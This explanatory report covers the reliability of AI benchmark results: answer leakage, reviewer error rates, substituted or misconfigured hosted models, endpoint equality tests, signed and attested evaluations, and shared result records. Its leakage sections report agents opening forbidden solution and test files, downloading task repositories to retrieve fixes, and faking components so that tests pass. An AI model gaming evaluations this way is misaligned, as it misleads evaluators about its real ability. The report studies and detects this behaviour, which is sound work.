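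Suspicious web addresses alone were a poor guide to leaked answers. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where these addresses appeared than on other questions. Wang and colleagues note that Han and others (2025) detected leaks by matching addresses on Hugging Face. That approach misses answers on forums and exam-preparation sites, and it can flag a page that doesn't show the answer. A useful trajectory therefore includes the text the agent received as well as the links. The text also matters because an auditor who opens the same link a year later may see different content.

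Commercial agents often don't provide this much detail. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had the addresses of visited pages but not the steps in between. They checked the pages by hand and found 60 of 100 MedQA questions there, along with the answers. Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks can't have added much to its score on this test. As in Cursor's study, the model could usually have answered correctly without them. The agent Valyu had no leaks on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical articles. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from those articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

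### How often trajectory reviewers are wrong

People can't read thousands of long trajectories, so most of these studies use a model to review them. The model's mistakes affect the reported leakage rate. Wang and colleagues compared their detector with human labels on Medbullets. It found 83.3% of the leaked answers and had no false positives, though there were only about ten leaks. On MedQA, human reviewers confirmed 94.85% of its flags but did not search for leaks it had missed.

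Other reviewers make the opposite mistake and flag runs that contain no violation. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their authorisation. An expert checked 100 runs, 50 of which a judging model had flagged. The judge missed no violations in this sample, but only 36 of its 50 flags were correct. After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, the judge wrongly flagged about 9.5% of the runs without a violation.

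A false-alarm rate of that size can matter a great deal or very little, depending on how common the behaviour is. If t is the true share of runs with retrieved answers, then

share flagged = recall × t + false-alarm rate × (1 − t),

where recall is the share of genuine cases that the reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it flags 63% of runs, the true share is (0.63 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 59%. If it flags 12%, the true share is only about 2%. Cursor's main conclusion would survive an error rate like this, but Datacurve's figure for the Claude models would nearly vanish.

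Both companies' reviewers may make fewer mistakes than that. A retrieved fix is easier to recognise than a breach of authorisation, because the reviewer can point to the exact step where the fix appeared and a person can check it. But without a measured false-alarm rate, readers can't tell how much of a low figure comes from real cases.

High recall alone is little evidence that a judge can detect errors, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. Mohammadi inserted single errors into correct trajectories from a simulated support desk and gave a judging model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of error left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, and it flagged the original, correct runs at exactly the same rate. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the rate on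 faulty ones, which gives zero here.

Detection can be more exact if evaluators prepare for it before the run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) placed the solutions and tests for 89 command-line tasks in a folder with a notice describing its contents. Software recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. Without any further instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of its runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit request not to open solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 16.3% of runs even when the instructions named the forbidden folder.

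The method uses no judging model, so every access it records is real. But it can't detect an agent that finds the solution somewhere else, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as minimums. Opening a file isn't always deceptive. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

### Blocking access and checking afterwards

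It is better to prevent lookups where the task allows it, because the score then needs no correction. Dan and colleagues let agents contact only the server that runs the model. With an open network, 32 of 642 Opus 5 runs had contacted sites that host code, and 25 had downloaded the task's own project. With the network restricted, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in a repaired version of the benchmark. The team had clarified many instructions and discarded 89 of the original tasks for that version. Restricting the network can't prevent a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

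Blocking one shortcut led some agents to try others. When they could not download a software component that a task required, agents using Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling sometimes made a fake one and stored it outside their patch. These solutions passed the tests in the agent's original environment but failed when Dan and colleagues applied only the patch to a fresh copy and reran the tests.

A hash of the original image would not have revealed the fakes, because it describes the environment before the agent changed it. The stored patch was enough to correct these scores without another run, but not the scores with retrieved fixes. A fake component inside the patch would still be there after the transfer, so the team also searches patches for signs of one.

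Several developers now block access to answers and also review the runs afterward. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models from the company Poolside, reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to this kind of cheating. Poolside removed the leaked history, had a judging model and people review the runs, and found no significant cheating. For *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for large workloads, researchers blocked pages with known answers and had an agent check all 60 runs for any that got through. The reviewing agent had to write down its evidence and could refer doubtful cases to a person.

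These reviews are possible only if someone has kept the trajectories. Publishing the trajectories would let outsiders repeat the review, but it could expose the test questions to future models.

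## Llama 4 Maverick and hosted models: establishing which model was tested

When a company hosts a model, a laboratory testing it addresses its prompts to a model name and has to trust that the expected model is answering. The laboratory can therefore log every step of a run and still not know which model wrote the replies. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of a well-known leaderboard because the entry was a different model from the one Meta released.

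### Two models called Maverick

The leaderboard belongs to LMArena (now called Arena), a site where the public votes on chatbots. A visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which model A beats model B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A model with a 50-point lead should therefore win about 57% of the time.

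Meta released Maverick on 5 April as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse on other platforms. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, including the prompts and replies. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth place under LMArena's "style control", which adjusts for length and formatting. LMArena said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer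 that the model was customised, and promised to add the public version. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd. The rank exaggerates the difference somewhat, since many models had nearly equal scores.

Two other explanations for the poor results circulated that week. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, blamed hosting companies that had not yet configured the models properly. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, found that its scoring code rejected answers written as "The best answer is A". Accepting them raised the smaller Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the company's index, and Maverick from 49 to 50. A developer with disappointing results could not have told from the score alone whether the cause was a different model, a badly configured host or an overly strict scorer.

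A lineage record with a hash of the tested weights would have shown anyone who compared it with the downloadable files that the model on LMArena was not the released one, although only Meta could have supplied that hash. Re-scoring could not have corrected the rating, because the voters had never seen the released model's replies.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had little to do with Llama by then, so his account may be second-hand. If it is right, every score could have had an accurate record, and readers would have needed to compare model identifiers across the results table to see that no single model had earned all of the scores.

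### What the leaderboard's organisers changed

The leaderboard's organisers, then called LMSYS (2024), had already introduced a rule in March 2024 that limited entries to models that third parties could use through open weights, an API or a public service. The rule did not cover how closely an entry had to match the model that its developer released.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, still had no such requirement, but it promised to publish all the votes behind the public rankings from July. The version dated 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. Scores from before the release remain preliminary until enough new votes come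 in.

Arena's policy relies on written confirmation and doesn't describe a technical check. It also matters whether "identical" covers the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The April policy let developers choose this prompt. Instructions to be friendly and use emoticons could change the votes without changing the weights or their hash. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions that choice.

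The policies still allow developers to test several unreleased variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that any developer may do this, subject to capacity, and that the policy had been public for over a year.

Equal access doesn't remove the statistical problem. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is. New votes after the release correct this, because the lucky errors don't repeat, but they don't correct for a variant that suits Arena's voters better than other users. In either case, a record of the winning entry would be accurate but would omit the other 26 variants.

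### Faults at the provider

Even the right model can give wrong replies if the servers running it are faulty. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs and denied deliberately reducing quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

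One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and became more frequent on 29 August, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of that model's requests. Another bug occasionally made the servers insert out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an English answer. The third involved the compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, and could make the servers overlook the most probable next token. Anthropic's notices, quoted by Willison (2025), list Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected by a bug that lasted from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Claude Opus 3.

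Willison notes in *Anthropic*, drawing on the company's account, that Anthropic's own evaluations had not picked up what users were reporting. This may be because an average score can hide such a fault. If 160 of the 1,000 requests in the chemistry benchmark had gone to the wrong servers, and the model's accuracy on those had fallen by ten percentage points, it would have lost 16 answers, or 1.6 points of its score. Two runs without the fault can differ by that much by chance.

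A content hash of the weights would not have revealed the 2025 problem, because the fault was in the software around the model file, which ran on three kinds of hardware. The file itself could have been intact throughout. During earlier complaints in 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said, in a comment reproduced by Willison, that every server loads the same unchanging model file and runs the same software.

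The most useful field in a lineage record would have been the time of each request. Once Anthropic had published the dates, a laboratory could have listed every run that overlapped with them. It could not have identified the affected replies, because only the provider knew which server had handled each request. If providers returned an identifier for the server configuration with every reply, a laboratory could repeat only the affected questions instead of the whole run.

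### The same weights on different hosts

Open weights remove part of the uncertainty about which model was tested, because anyone can compute their hash. But most laboratories don't have the hardware to run the largest models, so they rent access from a hosting company.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on several hosts, running the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME 32 times on each. Willison (2025) reports the results in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. The median score was 93.3% on each of six hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft Azure, and 36.7% on the lowest-scoring host.

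Artificial Analysis (2026) now regularly compares hosted models with a reference, which it produces by running the official weights on its own machines according to the developer's instructions. The tests cover tool use, scientific questions and recall from long documents. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool test, against 37% for the reference, because they read or formatted the model's requests for tools differently. For GLM-5.2, the strictest limits on reply length cut scores on the science questions to half the reference or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

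The differences also change over time. These are results for five hosts of gpt-oss-120b, with the recent figures from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*:

| Host | Median on AIME, August 2025 | Share of reference accuracy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 90% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 104% |
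| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 97% |

The two columns come from different tests, so they can't show how much any host improved or declined. But the two hosts that were lowest in this table in 2025 are highest in 2026. A record that gives the model and host but leaves out the date could therefore mislead.

### How a missing marker disabled Kimi K2's tools

The way a model is served can introduce errors, even when its weights are unchanged. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. In a test of 4,000 requests, the model produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 under vLLM.

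The engineer had recorded the version of vLLM and the exact commit of the model's files. To find the fault, the engineer built the prompts outside vLLM and sent them in as plain text, and most of the failures disappeared. That placed the problem in the chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the format the model was trained on. Investigation turned up three faults:

- The prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as ordinary text. vLLM had dropped the setting that adds the marker because, for security, it passes on only settings that a template explicitly declares.
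- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's computer code into the prompt.
- The code that reads tool calls expected identifiers such as "functions.search:2" and discarded valid calls labelled "search:2".

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to roughly 1,000. Much of the remaining gap arose because vLLM lacked a component of Moonshot's service that stops the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered. Moonshot's service also renames old identifiers before the model sees them. "Kimi K2" on the official service is therefore the weights plus several pieces of software, and a hash of the weights doesn't cover that software.

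Comparison with Moonshot's reference figures revealed the problem. In this case the pinned versions did help, because they let the engineer report the problem precisely and let other users check whether they had the corrected files. The old replies were not useful for re-scoring, except perhaps where the model had written a valid call that vLLM had failed to read.

Moonshot AI now publishes tests that hosts can run themselves. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* includes a check of tool calls and uses the AIME to stress-test long replies, because short benchmarks can miss the effects of compressed weights. The company also planned a public leaderboard of hosts.

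### Names that change their meaning or disappear

A provider can switch a hosted model's undated name to a newer version with little notice. In 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and Willison reports in *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"* that the change was announced in a single tweet.

Researchers can easily lose track of which version of a model they tested. *PriorProof* (Somani, July 2026) introduces a measure of how unusual a mathematical proof is and compares it with the judgement of two language models, "gpt-5" and "gpt-5-mini". Somani discloses that the run records contained no dated model identifiers, that nobody logged the dates of the runs, and that the temperature was the provider's default.

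Somani ran the best combination of model and prompt twice with the same settings, and the two runs disagreed on 17 of 100 items. Ordinary randomness or a change in the model version between runs could explain this. Dated model identifiers would have let a reader rule out the second explanation. Their absence also affects the human side of the study, because gpt-5-mini wrote the proof descriptions that the mathematicians read. Somani kept the requests and replies privately, so the comparison can be recalculated, but nobody can be sure of repeating it with the same models.

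A dated model name helps only as long as the provider keeps that model available. When Sarkar tried to repeat the measurements in his self-audit, half of the models were no longer available. A laboratory that stores a good sample of a model's replies while it is available can at least compare later versions with that sample.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An outsider can look for a substituted model without the provider's cooperation. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the statistical question of whether two endpoints, the addresses to which users send prompts, produce replies from the same distribution.

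The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect endpoint, several times each. The test then compares how similar the replies are within each group and between the groups. Gao and colleagues' preferred measure of similarity, k, counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between groups P and Q is

D = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q.

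If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose the trusted copy answers "red blood cells" and "red blood plasma", while the suspect endpoint answers "white blood cells" and "white blood plasma". The two replies within each group match in two positions. Between the groups, two pairs match in two positions and two pairs match in one, for an average of 1.5. So D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

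To find out whether that distance is unusually large, the tester can mix the replies, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate D, many times over. Four replies can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and two of those give a distance of 1. So although the two endpoints look different at a glance, four replies are too few to show that they differ.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 250 replies from each endpoint, 10 for each of 25 prompts, with none longer than 50 tokens. They set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of change, including compressed weights and hidden watermarks. It also detected light additional training more than half the time.

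Testing accuracy instead would take many more questions. A laboratory would need about 6,000 independent questions for each endpoint to detect a drop of two percentage points from 81.2% with a similar detection rate. Replies can change without becoming worse, though, and in Gao and colleagues' data the distance predicted differences in programming accuracy only moderately (R² = 0.39).

They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. An endpoint counted as different only if it failed at least half of ten repeated tests, which allowed for a common, harmless reduction in numerical precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one of them gave replies that differed from the real Llama 3 8B's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different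 company's model. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

The test can miss a substituted model. When it compared text instead of tokens, as an outsider usually has to, it detected a swap between Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller 8B version only 75% of the time. Models from the same family write similarly, and a dishonest host would save money by making this kind of swap. A host could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

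The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which doesn't exist outside the company for a closed model. A laboratory can detect changes in a closed model by comparing its replies with those stored a month earlier, but this can't establish that the earlier model was the right one. The method also needs repeated replies to the same prompt, which Arena's published contests mostly lack because visitors usually enter a new prompt each time.

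Later auditors have combined Gao and colleagues' test with other methods. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It first used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its replies to selected questions, and then applied the test to eight model configurations from three services. The two methods' results broadly agreed. At one service, both "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

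A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a different model, compressed weights, a wrong template or a changed setting. The tester can't inspect the server to find out.

### Signed model files

An attestation replaces this kind of inference with evidence from whoever runs the model. In the simplest form, a signed model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list came from the developer and that no file has changed since. For Kimi K2, the list would need to include the chat template as well as the weights.

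Signing takes little computation, because the computer reads each file once and creates the signature in a fraction of a second. If Meta had signed a list of files for the released Maverick and given LMArena a signed list for the experimental version, the two lists would have differed. But a signature shows only where the files came from, not which files a server loaded or what the server did with them.

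### Running the evaluation inside trusted hardware

Some processors can isolate a program so that even the owner of the computer can't read or alter its memory. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits* that developers and auditors use such a *trusted execution environment* for benchmarks, and they built a prototype that tested Llama 3.1. An evaluation of this kind works roughly as follows:

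1. The developer and the auditor agree on one program that contains the harness and the scoring code, and both compute its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the isolated area and computes the hash itself.
3. The processor signs that hash with a key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
4. Both parties check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
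5. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the benchmark, and issues a signed statement with those hashes and the score.

The developer never sees the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. This would suit a private benchmark such as FrontierMath.

The slowdown from this protection can be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested language models of up to 70 billion parameters on graphics processors that use it. The overhead was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest model, because the extra work is mainly moving data to and from the processor. Leading closed models are probably much larger and run on many processors at once, so these results may not apply to them.

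Readers of the statement have to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, and researchers have broken earlier generations of trusted hardware. Readers also have to inspect the program, or trust somebody who has, because a signed hash identifies the program without showing what it does.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for a trusted chip. It lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) apply this to benchmarks in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which, like a hash, ties the developer to those weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model on a public set of questions and generates a proof that the committed weights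 produced the outputs. Anyone can check the proof quickly. A user can later request a similar proof with an ordinary reply to confirm that the service still uses the weights that produced the score.

Generating the proofs is the difficult part, because the computer must express every multiplication in the model as an equation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, an image-recognition model small enough for a phone, and considered such methods too slow for large language models. But Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 1,000 chemistry questions would take about ten days on one machine, whereas the run itself took less than two and a half hours. That might be acceptable for a single high-stakes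 evaluation of a small model, but proofs for an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task would take far longer.

Proof systems of this kind also require whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model's decimal weights. The proof then applies to the converted model, which may answer some questions differently from the one customers use.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

In the chemistry example, somebody swapped two digits and published 82.1% instead of 81.2%. A reader with the signed statement would see that the published number doesn't match, and nobody could change the statement without invalidating the signature. An attested record can also prevent some kinds of run-time leakage. If the isolated program has no network connection, the agent can't have looked up the answers on the web, and readers don't have to take the laboratory's word for it.

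An attestation of the results for Maverick's experimental version would have been valid, since that model did receive those votes. Someone would still have had to compare its hash with the released model's hash to see that the two differed, and users of a hosted version would have needed evidence that their host was running the released files. An attestation also doesn't show how many other variants a developer tried. To show that, developers would have to register every run in a public log before seeing the result.

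The program can also be wrong. If Hugging Face had run DROP inside trusted hardware, the processor would have signed the hash of the official scoring code, and every signature would have been valid even though the code cut 12.25 down to 12. The attestation would have proved that the leaderboard ran the faulty test as specified.

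## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: shared records and what they leave out

An attestation covers a single run by one laboratory. Readers who want to compare scores from many laboratories have a more basic problem, because the results are spread across leaderboards, papers, company announcements and log files in incompatible formats. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, launched Every Eval Ever, which converts such results to one format and collects them in a public database. The coalition's Evaluation Cards website combines these records with other information and shows what is missing.

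### Scores from 31 formats

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 230,000 results, originally in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The true number of models is smaller because the database counts different spellings of a model's name separately. Its list of the 25 most tested models includes both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", each with about 600 runs.

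Most of the data is second-hand. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face. For 227,189 runs (99%), the company that hosted the model is either missing from the record or listed as "unknown".

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that sources identified the hosting platform 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time. These figures are not comparable because the first gives every result equal weight, while the second gives each of the 31 formats equal weight. When both are calculated with equal weight for each format, the platform is slightly better documented than the temperature, at 27% against 23%.

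### One record, field by field

The chemistry score from earlier sections might look like this in Every Eval Ever's format:

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "chemistry/example-ai/model-x/1793705400",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:00:00Z",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1793705400",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
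    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "example-harness", "version": "9"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model X",
    "id": "example-ai/model-x",
    "inference_platform": "example-ai"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "chemistry",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other", "dataset_name": "chemistry-v3"},
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": false, "score_type": "continuous",
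                      "min_score": 0, "max_score": 1},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.812},
    "generation_config": {"generation_args": {"max_tokens": 4000}}
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl", "file_path": "example_samples.jsonl",
    "hash_algorithm": "sha256", "checksum": "b8d0...", "total_rows": 1000
  }
}
```

The first timestamp is when the laboratory ran the test, and the second is when somebody created the record. Only the second is mandatory. The "source_metadata" block shows whether the score comes from a run or from a document, and whether the evaluator developed the model. The next two blocks identify the harness and the model. If the model runs on the laboratory's own computers, the record includes the name and version of the serving software instead of the hosting platform.

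Each entry under "evaluation_results" describes one metric, including its range and whether a lower number is better. These details matter for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(total loss / N).

To compute perplexity, some programs divide the total loss by the number of tokens and others by the number of words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total loss gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Unless the metric's name specifies which count was used, a reader could mistake the gap for a difference between two versions of the model.

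The settings block is optional. This example omits the temperature, which the format treats as unreported instead of filling in a default.

The last block is also optional and links to a second file with one line per question. For question 417, where the answer key wrongly gives B and the model correctly answered C, the line would include:

| Field | Content | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| input | The question and the reference answer B | Checking the key |
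| sample_hash | A hash of the question and reference answer together | Finding questions that differ between two runs |
| output | The model's full reply | Re-scoring |
| answer_attribution | The extracted answer C and the extraction method | Finding replies that the scoring code misread |
| evaluation | A score of 0, marked incorrect | Recalculating the total |
| error | Empty here, but can hold a timeout or server error | Separating failed requests from wrong answers |

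With this file, a reader could answer some questions that the PROV record left open. The error field would show that the server rejected 30 requests in run D. If somebody corrected the key for question 417 from B to C, that question's hash would change, and comparing the two files would show which question was affected.

The main thing an Every Eval Ever record lacks, compared with the PROV record, is the exact version of each input. It has no dedicated field for a hash of the scoring code. For a dataset on Hugging Face, version 0.2.0 of the schema has fields for the repository, split and question IDs, but not the revision. Contributors can add these details in free-form fields. Drupal, a project that makes website software, plans to use those fields for its own metadata, and wants its records to cover the versions of the dataset, marking rubric and judging model. But a search across laboratories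 will miss these details unless everyone gives them the same names.

For agents, version 0.2.0 of the schema records the test environment's type, such as Docker, and the name or path of a configuration file. A comment in the schema leaves open whether to store the whole configuration. A file name such as "compose.yaml" would not show whether an agent on SWE-Bench Pro could reach the web or read the project's later history.

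### What the converters drop

Three converters turn logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect harness into shared records. The original logs contain more detail, so a laboratory should keep them even after publishing the shared records.

An Inspect log contains the task and its arguments, the dataset, the model path, package versions, settings, the planned steps, the scores and a trace of each sample. The converter keeps much of this, including the prompt template, tools, limits, tool calls and error messages. But it uses the package versions only to identify the evaluation library, and in describing the mapping, Batzner and colleagues do not say where the task's arguments or the run's summary counters go. The converter also standardises model names, so "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" may become "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The new name adds a date but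 removes Azure, so a reader has to check the separate platform field to learn where the model ran.

HELM stores a run in several files, one of which records the time of each request. The converter uses the earliest time as the start of the run, and the format for individual questions has no field for the other times. A laboratory would have needed those times after Anthropic's 2025 server faults.

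The lm-evaluation-harness converter includes individual replies only if the harness logged them and the user sets an extra option to request them. If a question has no numeric score, the converter records 0 and marks the answer as incorrect. A missing result can therefore look like a wrong answer, as happened in the harness that recorded server errors as wrong answers. The overall score comes from a separate file, so comparing it with the average of the individual scores could reveal the error.

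### Checking HELM's published results

Batzner and colleagues tested the format by rerunning three older models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing each question's score with HELM's published one. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three involved Entity-Matching, a test in which models decide whether two product listings describe the same item.

Both versions of Entity-Matching had the same 1,000 example IDs, but none of the content hashes matched. HELM assigns IDs by position after drawing a random sample from a table. A newer version of pandas, a package for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed selected different products. Matching by ID would have paired unrelated questions without warning. The hashes revealed the fault, but the team had to recreate the old software environment to find the cause.

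In another comparison, HELM's published replies from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new replies had text and some scored higher. The original replies had begun with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. The shared records showed that the replies were empty, but not why. The team found from HELM's files and source code that the two runs had used different hosting software.

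The third discrepancy was mostly chance. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge with a temperature of 1.0, about 92% of the scores agreed. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, two independent runs agree on that question with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This is 1 for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.5 for one where p is 0.5. If 84% of the questions had a p of 0 or 1 and 16% had a p of 0.5, the runs would agree on 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 92% of them. In the actual comparison, however, HELM's settings specified five replies per question, but its published file contained only one, while the new run stored all five. A record of the settings alone would not have shown that difference.

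### How Evaluation Cards computes its signals

Evaluation Cards combines Every Eval Ever's records with benchmark descriptions and model details. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to summarise papers and dataset pages. Release dates, sizes and other model details come from public catalogues. The software then matches the different names used for each model and benchmark, and places each score in a hierarchy that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric.

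It computes four signals from the combined data:

| Signal | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes certain settings needed to repeat the run |
| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields are filled in for the benchmark |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and the benchmark's risk categories |
| Comparability | Whether reported scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

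The provenance signal covers much less than a lineage record. In the chemistry example, it would show that an independent laboratory reported 81.2%, but not which answer key, prompt or scoring code produced that score. According to EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, every score also links to the document it came from. A reader could use that link to catch a copying mistake, but it doesn't show how the score was calculated.

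The identity of whoever reported a score can also be unclear. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists an unresolved problem with the record field that distinguishes developers from independent evaluators. For scores taken from LLM Stats, a site that collects them from elsewhere, one proposed correction would base the label on whoever produced the score and still list LLM Stats as the collector. Otherwise, a developer's own result could appear to be independent evidence.

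### What the June paper found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to an earlier set of records and reported three main gaps in the documentation:

| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic reproducibility field | 48,698 of 50,461 | 96.5% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporter | About 48,970 of 49,865 | 98.2% |
| Metric groups from several organisations whose scores differ by more than the threshold | 94 of 181 | 51.9% |

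For ordinary tests, the basic settings were only the temperature and the maximum reply length. For agents, they also included the harness, the plan and the run's limits, but no agent result included the plan or the limits. For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

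A field may be blank because someone left out the setting when copying the score, even though the evaluator had published it. For example, Hugging Face published the harness version behind its Open LLM Leaderboard, but Batzner and colleagues' description of the converter for that leaderboard mentions the scores and basic model details, not the harness version.

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which supplies many of the fields. The low median may therefore reflect how few descriptions the tool has produced as well as how poorly developers document their benchmarks.

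The 51.9% describes 181 groups, which are unlikely to be a random sample because people choose which models and tests to repeat, so it doesn't mean that half of all benchmark scores are unreliable. Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters exceed the threshold, which would be about 65 of some 900 pairs. The two percentages use different units, because one pair can have several metrics.

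### Why the headline figure fell to 78%

On 11 November 2026, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* put the share of results with a reproducibility gap at 78%, down from 96.5%. The database had grown and the definition had changed, as EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* explains:

| | June paper | November site |
|---|---|---|
| Results checked | 50,461 | 134,652 |
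| Share with a gap | 96.5% | 78% |
| Checked for ordinary tests | Temperature, maximum length | Decoding settings, output length, harness, harness version, test set |
| Added for agents | Harness, plan, limits | Context handling, number of attempts |
| Added for reasoning models | Nothing | Reasoning budget |

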